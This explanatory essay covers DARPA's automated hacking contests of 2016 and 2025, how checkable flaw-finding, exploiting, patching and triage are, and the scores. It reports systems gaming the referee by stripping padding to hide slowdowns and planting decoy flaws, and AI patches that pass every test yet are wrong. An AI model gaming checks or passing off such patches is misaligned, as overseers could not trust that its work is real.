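# What automated hacking competitions reveal about uneven growth in AI capabilities

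## What hacking machines are asked to do, and how their success is checked

In automated hacking competitions, computer systems called cyber reasoning systems search software for flaws, prove that the flaws exist and repair them, without human help once the contest starts. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has held two large competitions of this kind. In the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, more than 100 teams competed for seven places in the final, according to DARPA's *CGC*, the program's official page. In that final, on August 4, 2016, the machines competed against one another on software written for the contest. In the second, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, seven systems that used language models found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point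 for cyber defense* (2025).

These systems do several jobs, and success is easier to check in some than in others. A computer can detect whether a program crashes, but experienced maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, can disagree about whether the crash matters for security. This difference bears on the wider question of whether AI abilities grow faster where a computer can check success than where checking takes judgment, and whether an observer could predict the pattern of growth. An answer would help people forecast dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused them or lost control of them.

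### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

Suppose a visitor types a name into a program at a public library's front desk. The program stores the name in a space with room for twenty characters. Right after that space in memory, it keeps a mark that shows whether the person is a reader or a member of staff. Staff can open everyone's borrowing records. The programmer assumed that no name would be longer than twenty characters, so the program doesn't check the length.

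That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. This kind is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a fixed space than the space can hold (Brooks, 2017, *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*). A long name spills into the neighboring memory. Often the only result is a crash, but someone who chose the name carefully might change the mark from reader to staff and then read the records. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain control of a system or take data from it. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers do not know about it.

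A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two that measures the name before storing it. A patch that passes every automatic test is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. For example, a programmer might stop the crash by making the program refuse every name longer than ten characters. If the library's tests use only short names, they will all pass, but many readers will no longer be able to sign in.

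### How machines look for flaws

The oldest widely used technique is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer would start from a few sample names, alter them at random and soon produce one that is too long. Brooks notes that fuzzing does badly when a stretch of code runs only after a very specific input, because random changes will almost never produce that input.

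Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and solves for values that reach a chosen point in the code. If *n* is the length of the name, the solver looks for an *n* greater than 20 and finds 21 without trying any names. But each yes-or-no branch can double the number of routes through a program, so thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion routes, a problem called path explosion. Mechanical Phish, one of the 2016 finalists, therefore left much of the search to a fuzzer and used symbolic execution selectively.

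A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. It reads source code, writes an input or a change, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the 2025 final using the finalists' code and the organizers' database. They found that language models helped most where the system already had a hint about the flaw's location, or where an input had to satisfy a complicated format or condition.

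The 2016 contest was based on capture the flag, a hacking game played by people. Organizers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and players prove they broke in by producing it. Some events consist of separate puzzles. In others, each team defends its own copy of the same software while attacking the other teams' copies, as the machines did in 2016.

### Five tasks on one scale

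A checkable success signal is a fast, automatic test of whether an attempt succeeded that takes few resources to run. A judgment-heavy task is one whose success only skilled people can assess, or which nobody can assess until long afterwards. Most real work falls between the two. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, on tasks that are easier to check than to do, lists five properties that make a task checkable: people agree on what a good solution is, one check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks the real quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. A task can have each property to varying degrees, so checkability is better treated as a scale than as two categories.

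| Task | Usual check | Time for one check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a fault | The program crashes | Seconds | Whether the fault matters for security |
| Exploiting it | The machine produces the flag | Seconds | Little, if someone has planted a flag |
| Repairing it | The program builds, the crash is gone, the tests pass | Minutes | Whether the repair holds for every input and breaks nothing |
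| Judging a report | A maintainer's verdict | Hours to days | Whether another maintainer would agree |
| Deciding what to do when | The final score | The whole contest | Which decisions earned the score |

Few tasks are easier to check than triggering a fault. An input that shows a flaw is real is called a proof of vulnerability. In 2016 it had to work as an exploit, but in 2025 it only had to trigger the fault. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the false-alarm rate near zero for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, but high for scanners that rely on AI agents alone. However, one flaw in the 2025 final crashed its program only on the second run, so a single test could miss it. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, and systems that ran theirs only once discarded valid proofs.

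A crash is enough to prove that a program fails on at least one input. No number of runs without a crash can prove that it never fails, because that claim covers every possible input. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses this as its example of work that is hard to verify, since code may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a formal proof or a full security audit.

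Exploiting a flaw is usually much harder than triggering it, but success is no harder to check, and the scale concerns only the difficulty of checking. A flag can be a long random string, which nobody guesses by luck. In 2016, a machine proved a weakness in an opponent's software to a referee, and a successful proof counted as a captured flag. Flags give no partial credit. A fuzzer can measure how much of a program its inputs have reached so far, but a machine one step short of the flag scores zero, the same as a machine that never started.

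Repairs are harder to check than crashes, because a patch should work for every input and tests cover only a few. The usual check has three parts: the patched program still builds, the input that used to crash it no longer does, and the project's tests still pass. Without the tests, a machine could defend any program by disabling it, so the 2016 referee also checked that patched software responded correctly and had not slowed down. These checks are all automatic but slower than a crash test; building one of the 2025 programs took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes.

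To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues ran two standard repair agents on the 63 planted flaws and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. Of these patches, 20 of the 53 from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler research agent. One faulty patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the library draw the wrong colors along edges. The Claude Code trial cost about $120 in model fees, and reading its patches took a person-week.

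Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarizes a 2026 dispute that is partly about how to check patches. The security company 1Password found that AI systems fully fixed complex vulnerabilities, without materially changing what the program did, 26 percent of the time. A later review criticized some of the study's prompts and reported that 86 percent of patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Both figures can be correct, because a patch can block one exploit and leave the program vulnerable to others. Google has engineers review the AI patches that OSS-Fuzz proposes even after the patches pass the tests, though Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure.

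When systems judge bug reports, the correct answer is itself partly a matter of opinion. In the 2025 final, the organizers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, of which eight were valid. The best system judged ten correctly, while marking every report valid would have scored eight. Three teams tried to make the task less subjective by relying mainly on whether they had a crash that matched the report. A matching crash can confirm a report, but the lack of one doesn't show that the report is invalid.

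Unlike the organizers, maintainers have no answer key. On November 5, 2026, the developers of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, received 45 reported vulnerabilities from an AI scanning service that Anthropic runs. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong. So the scanner had found a real defect in 41 cases, and the disagreement was over whether 36 of those defects counted as vulnerabilities. The curl developers had also been raising their threshold for the lowest grade of severity, and might well have confirmed more of the same reports a year earlier.

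Official definitions help little here. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen, and most depend on whether someone could exploit or trigger the weakness, which is the point in dispute. Formal scoring does not remove the disagreement either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports that 85 percent of the evaluators in its sample found CVSS, a popular system for grading the severity of flaws, inconsistent, although 80 percent considered it useful. Assessing reports is also slow. Stenberg says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each one takes hours to days. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now working out which possible flaws are real, rather than finding them.

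The systems also have to make strategic decisions, such as which program to examine first, how much computing to give it, and whether to submit a patch now or test it for another hour. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a paper from one of the finalist teams, reports that in 2025 a crash proof was worth up to two points, a patch up to six, and a correct verdict on a report up to one. The organizers multiplied each value by 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × time allowed), so a valid patch earned 6 points at the start, 4.5 at half time and 3 at the deadline. Rushing could also lose points, because wrong submissions were penalized. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system with half its submissions wrong lost 6 percent of its points on that challenge, and one with 60 percent wrong lost 13 percent.

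The value of an extra hour of testing depends on how good the patch already is, which is unknown when the machine has to choose. Its builders could not step in, because they could no longer interact with the system after deploying it (*PatchIsland*, 2026). Teams received one score for all these decisions after about 143 hours, with only three unscored practice rounds beforehand to learn from. The score reflected accidents as well as skill. One finalist fell from second place to third on accuracy penalties, and another stopped working when its central machine ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a low score reflects weak ability, outages or strategy.

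### What the scale is supposed to predict

Wei uses the scale to predict AI progress. He proposes a "verifier's law", under which the more checkable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI far stronger on checkable tasks. The main training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from its own attempts and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), likewise calls verifiability the most predictive feature to look at. He asks whether a system can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

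*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes part of this, using δ for how far people disagree about the right answer. If δ is zero and a fast checker exists, disagreement adds no noise to the reward. No deterministic checker can be right every time if δ is above zero, which is plausibly the case for verdicts like those on the curl reports. But the result only separates zero disagreement from some disagreement. A checker that is right nineteen times in twenty may be good enough for training, and the result does not rule out fast progress on judgment-heavy work.

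People can also make a task easier to check. In Wei's example, reading someone else's code is slow, but a thorough set of test cases, once written, can check any number of answers in moments. Similarly, contest organizers who plant flaws in software can quickly check reports against a list of what they planted. A contest may therefore make security work look easier to check than it is in ordinary software, where nobody has a list of the flaws.

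The forecast is hard to test. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which researchers compare models, have been easy to check, and that AI has so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. This weakens his case because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so slow growth in judgment-heavy work may be hard to distinguish from growth that nobody has measured. The 2025 contest partly avoids this problem because it gave the same machines tasks that varied in how easy they were to check, on the same software, in the same week.

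## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

The first contest tested whether a machine could play a full game of capture the flag without human help. More than 100 teams registered, but most never played. The qualifying event in June 2015 had 28 participants, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), a page by LegitBS, the group that then ran the human contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. In 24 hours, the 28 teams analyzed 131 programs written for the event and together found flaws in at least 99. At that stage, a crash was enough to prove a flaw.

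The seven finalists included a team from the defense company Raytheon, several groups of university researchers, and two people from the University of Idaho.

### A simplified arena

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. A program asks its operating system for services, such as reading input or reserving memory, through system calls. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that DECREE had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. DECREE programs could exchange data, reserve and release memory, get random numbers and stop, but they could not open a file.

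DECREE's small set of system calls saved the teams a great deal of work, because symbolic execution needs a hand-written description of what each call does. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of Shellphish, the University of California, Santa Barbara team that built Mechanical Phish, thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. DECREE's simplicity also limits how far the results apply to ordinary software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for driverless cars, which took place in a desert, and expect that the 2016 machines would have done as badly on real software as those cars would have in a city.

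DARPA simplified the programs themselves much less. They included games, databases, web servers and a system for ordering pizza, and the machines received them as compiled code, without the source code that a programmer would read. Each machine had 64 servers and no network connection to the outside, an arrangement called an air gap, so its builders could not reach it.

The final had 96 rounds over nine hours and twelve minutes, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Team Shellphish counts 95, probably because the organizers numbered the first round 0. Most rounds had 15 programs in play. The machines sent their patched programs and exploits to a central referee, which installed the programs and launched the exploits.

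The final required stronger proof of a vulnerability than the qualifier had. An exploit had to either crash the program in a way that showed control over it or read four secret bytes from its memory. Patching a program took it out of service for one round, during which the other machines could download the patched version and search it for remaining flaws.

### Scoring a round

The organizers wanted a referee that needed no people. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, say that the number of submissions alone ruled out scoring by hand, so the rules could not depend on expert judgment of any kind. For each program in each round, the referee computed:

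score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for the test cases that the machine's copy of the program passed and one for the copy's speed, memory use and size compared with the original's. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the copy in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents that the machine exploited, so a machine that exploited two of them got 1.33.

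Suppose 15 programs are in play and some machine has a working exploit for three of them. A system that does nothing keeps perfect availability because the original programs work as they should. It earns 200 points on each of the 12 unexploited programs and 100 on each of the other three, for a total of 12 × 200 + 3 × 100 = 2,700. The highest possible total is 15 × 400 = 6,000, for a machine that defends every program and exploits every program on all six opponents.

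Some actions were worth much more than others under the formula. A machine that exploited a single opponent raised its own score on that program from 200 to 233 and cut the opponent's from 200 to 100, so the opponent lost three times as many points as the attacker gained. A machine that replaced a program nobody was exploiting lost 200 points because the program was out of service for a round, and it saved 100 points in every later round in which the patch stopped an exploit. The patch therefore had to stop exploits in two rounds to make up for that loss, and in more if it slowed the program down.

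In the qualifier, a machine that handed a program back unchanged scored zero, because the organizers tried their own exploits on every submission. They dropped those exploits for the final because they expected the machines to keep changing their patches in response to attacks, so that exploits prepared in advance would soon stop working. As a result, a machine in the final lost security points only if another machine exploited it. Price and colleagues suggest that keeping the organizers' exploits might have given the machines more reason to defend themselves.

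### The results

Mayhem won the first prize of $2 million. It was built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Xandra, built by a team from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, won $1 million for second place, and Mechanical Phish won $750,000 for third. The table gives the scores and counts that Team Shellphish published. A captured flag is one successful exploit against one opponent in one round.

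| Machine | Team | Final score | Programs it exploited | Flags it captured | Programs on which opponents exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
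| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

The ranking is a poor measure of hacking ability. Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs, captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest programs, yet it came third. Xandra came second with exploits for only four programs. Jima captured only 22 flags in the whole contest but finished within 9 percent of the winner's score.

Publications differ on how many programs were in the final. The organizers' count, in Price and colleagues, is 82, of which the machines exploited 20. Team Shellphish also counts 82. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives 20 of 82 in its introduction and 20 of 87 a page later, without explaining the difference. It cites DARPA's file archive and the Shellphish article for the second figure, but the article gives 82. The count of 82 is better supported, though the machines exploited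 about a quarter of the programs on either count.

Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Its builders blame part of the gap on their own mistakes, including a stray line of code that disabled one way of producing exploits for every challenge made up of several programs. They also think their approach was too limited. Mechanical Phish had a few methods for each known kind of crash, but it couldn't go back and prepare a program's memory before triggering the flaw, as people often do. It therefore depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash with the memory already in the right state.

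### How Mayhem won while idle

Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. Its builders noticed the problem from data the organizers handed out during the day. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast episode made by their company, they say Mayhem was supposed to send something to its opponents every round, even if only a decoy, but it had stopped. The power readings showed that it was still computing. The rules barred the team from touching it, and some of them were close to tears.

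Mayhem won despite stalling. DARPA later published the scores of every round, and they show that Mayhem earned 125,028 points from round 50 to the end. A system that did nothing would have earned about 125,300. Xandra earned 126,566 and was the only machine to outscore Mayhem over those rounds. The other five kept attacking and patching, and scored less than they would have by stopping. Mayhem's lead over Xandra shrank from 9,544 points after round 49 to 8,006 at the end.

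Mayhem's early lead came partly from leaving most programs alone and patching only ten. Alex Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi that Mayhem looked for signs that an exploit was likely. For instance, if it found a flaw within seconds, it patched the program because other machines would probably find the flaw too. It also sent opponents inputs that crashed a program but could not exploit it, to try to make them waste a round on a patch.

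Two analyses estimated the score of a system that connected at the start and then did nothing. Team Shellphish calculated 255,678 points, which would have beaten its own machine by 1,226 and taken third place. This calculation assumes that once any machine had exploited a program, the idle system would have lost security points on that program in every later round. An independent analysis of the published score files made a milder assumption, counting a program as exploited only in rounds when an exploit worked against at least one machine. It calculated 258,500 points, which would also have taken third place.

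If all six opponents had patched a program, an exploit that would have worked on the original might have failed everywhere or gone unused, and neither analysis would count it. Team Shellphish thinks this was rare, because Mayhem patched so little that nearly every exploit still had a target. The independent analysis used the referee's scores without verifying them. Neither analysis could replay the contest with an idle system in it. Such a system would never have patched and so would have been an easy target, and the other machines would probably have scored somewhat more.

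The score files also show that the idle system's third place was mostly due to weak attacks. If one program in play for one round counts as one case, the final had 1,422 cases, and machines exploited an opponent in 259 of them, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent, an untouched program was as safe as a patched one. If exploits had worked in 70 percent of cases, the idle system would have earned only about 185,000 points.

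In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the program manager, Mike Walker, said the event gave "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible." The machines found flaws and wrote working patches in hours rather than months, with no human help. But in most cases there was no attack to defend against, so the scores can't show that this defense was worthwhile.

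### The decision to patch

Shellphish lost the contest because of how it decided when to patch. In the months before the final, the team considered four policies: never patch, patch when an opponent attacks, patch after sending out its own exploit, or patch everything. Patching when attacked was the best policy in principle, but a machine could not easily tell an attack from the other traffic it received. The reasoning for patching after sending out an exploit was that if Mechanical Phish, the team's machine, could exploit a program, other machines probably could too.

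The team decided only a few hours before the start to patch every program. It expected machines to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, because roughly that share had crashed in the qualifier and Mechanical Phish could exploit about the same share of practice programs. Machines actually exploited 24 percent. The team lost about 17,000 points just from the rounds when patching took programs out of service, and Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches because they broke or slowed the programs.

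Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under the other policies:

| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | First |

If the team had patched only after an attack, it would have beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points and won another $1.25 million with the same exploits and patches. These figures assume that its opponents would have behaved exactly as they did, and the team calls them fantasy. It points out that every competitor has a similar story. Mayhem, for example, might have won by far more if it had kept working.

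Other teams misjudged the same decision. Price and colleagues found that several lost points by replacing programs that nobody exploited. Some teams also misunderstood how the referee measured speed and memory, because DARPA kept the details secret to prevent gaming. This part of the contest is weak evidence on the wider question about checkable tasks. The machines did worst at the task with the slowest and vaguest feedback, but they were following rules that people had written beforehand. At Shellphish, it was people who made the error of judgment, and they had too little information about how good the other machines would be.

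The automatic referee also had problems. No machine could have patched a program by the first round in which it appeared, so all seven should have had the same availability in those rounds. Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9824, its own, to 0.9985. That gap of 1.6 percentage points is larger than the differences in final score between third and fourth place and between fifth and sixth. Measuring one program could also affect the measurements of another. After Mechanical Phish patched a single program in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched programs collapsed, and it withdrew all those patches. It earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, while an idle system would have earned 8,700.

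The teams also satisfied the referee in ways the organizers had not intended. DARPA wanted machines to repair the particular flaw in a program, and disliked general protections that leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Such protections usually slow a program down, so the organizers expected the penalty for slowness to discourage them. But many contest programs were so small that almost any change would have looked like a large slowdown, so the organizers had padded every program with a useless document and a calculation on it. Teams learned to strip out this padding, which made up for the slowdown from adding general protections. Many patched programs ended up faster than the originals.

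One team hid a decoy flaw in most of its patched programs where no exploit could reach it during the contest, and several opponents wasted exploits on it. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that an opponent's patch had accidentally introduced, although the organizers had published the patches partly to allow this.

### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON. The organizers, LegitBS, had rebuilt their game in DARPA's format so that a machine could take part. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The next team up had 73,368, and the winner, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555. These are the official scores, which LegitBS recalculated after finding that its system had not rerun exploits in later rounds as promised.

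Mayhem therefore earned 63 percent of the winners' score, but that figure overstates how close it came, because a team in this format collects points for every program that nobody exploits, whether or not the team has done any work. The order of the teams is more informative. Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

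In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* (Vamosi), another episode of the company's podcast, Mayhem's makers gave several reasons for the result. One was that the human contest had about a dozen programs, all very hard, while the machines' final had dozens, most of them easy or of medium difficulty. Another was that Mayhem had never run on the organizers' equipment. DARPA was so worried about leaks that it had the DEF CON organizers write their own version of the referee, and nobody had a real chance to test Mayhem with it.

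Both versions gave each team a record of the data reaching its programs, which players study to learn what their opponents are doing, but the DEF CON version swapped sender and receiver. An exploit that PPP had sent to Mayhem therefore appeared as one that Mayhem had sent to PPP. People on the other teams noticed the error and mentally switched the labels. Mayhem could not interpret the record until Rebert spent much of a night correcting for the swap, after which it found a few more crashes. The DEF CON rules allowed such help, so Mayhem, which came last, was not fully autonomous there.

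The people who gave these explanations have a product to sell, but they don't claim Mayhem would otherwise have won, and Rebert says it did not do well against people. The swapped labels also show how badly the machine coped with a fault its builders had not foreseen. A teammate thought the contest never gave a clear picture of how good Mayhem was.

Mayhem beat the champions, PPP, to one exploit. PPP had found a flaw that let them write a single zero into the wrong place in memory. They could crash the program with it, but thought turning it into an exploit would be very tedious. While one of their best players was still working on it, Mayhem began using an exploit for the same flaw against them. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, and saw other teams do the same. Human teams sometimes hid back doors in their patches to punish anyone who copied them, but PPP knew that Mayhem did not,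 because some PPP members had helped build it.

### What human hints added

Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, so at DEF CON its members could play alongside their own machine, Mechanical Phish. The machine used the inputs they gave each program as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input, which often let it reach parts of a program it could not have reached alone. The team finished tenth, but nobody knows where the same people would have finished without the machine.

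A follow-up experiment separated the two contributions. In *Rise of the HaCRS* (HaCRS stands for "human-assisted cyber reasoning system"), Shoshitaishvili and colleagues selected the 85 of DARPA's 250 challenge programs that a person could use by typing text. They hired just over 300 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and did not require any knowledge of computer science. Five computer science students also took part.

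Each worker saw a short description of a program and a record of how others had used it, and tried to make the program do something it had not done before, rather than look for flaws. The system suggested words that the program might recognize and listed messages that nobody had yet made it print. It passed the workers' inputs to the fuzzer as starting points and showed the fuzzer's new inputs to the workers. The experiments cost about $2,000 in payments to workers and produced more than 21,000 different inputs.

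| Who or what produced the inputs | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0 | 47% |
| Online workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

The online workers crashed no programs on their own, but the full system crashed 20 more programs with human help than without it, a 55 percent increase. Human input helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did. The students made little difference to the totals, probably because there were only five of them and they tried only 23 of the programs.

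The experiment is a limited guide to the contest. It counted crashes, while the final required exploits, so it doesn't show how many of the 20 extra flaws a machine could have used. The choice of programs also favored people, who couldn't have worked with unreadable input. Even among the chosen programs, human help worked better on some than on others. On six programs that needed technical knowledge and gave users few clues about their purpose, a fuzzer with human help reached 17 percent of the code, while a fuzzer with symbolic execution reached 42 percent.

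People helped most where a program resembled something from ordinary life. To get far into the pizza program, a user has to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The workers reached 52 percent of its code, and the automatic methods reached 19 percent. The workers also recognized another program as a calculator, though it showed only an empty prompt, and typed in sums with the brackets in the right places. Symbolic execution struggled there because the code that reads the sums has too many possible paths. The researchers then ran the fuzzer for an hour on each set of inputs. It found no crash from the automatic inputs, but it crashed the calculator by adding one symbol to a worker's sum.

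## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025

DARPA's second contest kept the central rule of the first, that nobody could help a system once scoring had started, but changed most of the others. The systems no longer attacked one another. Instead, the organizers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs written in C and Java, and each system searched the same copies on its own. The systems received the source code and could use commercial language models.

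The 2016 final is a poor baseline for the 2025 results because, by 2025, a proof of vulnerability no longer had to work as an exploit. The 2015 qualifier is a closer match because a crash was enough there too. Its teams together found flaws in at least 76 percent of the programs, and the 2025 finalists together found 86 percent of the planted flaws. The rates are similar, but the 2025 software was far more complicated than the programs written for the first contest. Wireshark, a network analyzer used in the 2025 final, has 4.9 million lines of code.

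The organizers also made repairs worth more than discoveries. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), program manager Andrew Carney said many people were already working on automatic discovery, but the gap was in writing patches quickly enough.

### From 42 entrants to seven

The contest began with 42 entrants. In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx (DARPA, 2024). The seven best teams each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems before the final.

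According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal exposed a problem with the rules: a patch counted only if the same system had also proved that the flaw existed. This hurt systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a proof, and the organizers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams.

The final had 53 challenges, but the organizers scored only 48 because the other five lacked harnesses, small programs that pass generated inputs to one part of the software. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects and contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The US health research agency, ARPA-H, had joined as a sponsor, so the projects included medical imaging software as well as general tools such as curl.

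In 16 of the scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and the systems had 12 hours to find it. In the other 32, the systems received a program and an imitation of a developer's proposed change to it, and had six hours to check the change for flaws it introduced. Eight of these changes contained no planted flaw and were included only to test whether the systems would find real ones.

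Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models over the roughly 143 hours of the contest. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking ideas from old ones, to make sure that no model had seen the answers in training.

### Points for pairing a flaw with its repair

The systems could submit proofs (worth up to 2 points), patches (up to 6) and verdicts on reported flaws (up to 1). They could also submit bundles, which grouped a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points and a wrong one could lose up to 7, because the organizers reasoned that good grouping saves developers the most time and bad grouping wastes the most.

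The organizers then multiplied each system's points on a challenge by an accuracy factor. Team Atlanta, the winners, give the formula, in which *r* is the share of submissions that were correct:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Because of the fourth power, a small share of incorrect submissions barely lowers a system's score. A system with 90 percent of its submissions correct loses only 0.01 percent of its points.

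The table gives the scores and spending from Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The columns for each kind of submission already include the accuracy factor.

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
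| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | $600 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a team of researchers from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. Shellphish, which had come third in 2016, came fifth.

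Patches counted for even more than their point values suggest. Nearly all the bundles paired a proof with a patch the system had written from it, so a good patch usually earned points twice. Seven of the eight failed bundles failed because the patch was bad, and the other because the system had paired the wrong items. Patches and bundles together made up 78 percent of Team Atlanta's score. 42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth even though it earned more from proofs than any team except the winners.

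The accuracy factor moved Trail of Bits ahead of Theori into second place. Theori had 227.0 points before the factor was applied and Trail of Bits had 220.0, but Theori lost 16.3 points to it and Trail of Bits lost only 0.6. Finishing third instead of second cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Most of Theori's wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges, and its other submissions were much more accurate than its average.

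### Three ways to count the same results

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The numbers of flaws found (54) and repaired (43) did not change, so the share found rose from 77 to 86 percent and the share repaired from 61 to 68 percent. The older percentages still circulate because they appear in the slides from the award ceremony, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

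The corrected announcement has another error. It says the teams patched 68 percent of the vulnerabilities "identified", but 43 is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those that the systems found. The distinction affects the comparison with the semifinal:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
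| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The share of planted flaws that the systems found rose much more than the share of found flaws that they repaired, so most of the rise in repairs came from finding more flaws. Neither rise is a clean measure of a year's progress, because the final used different software, let teams manage their own computers and no longer required a proof for every patch.

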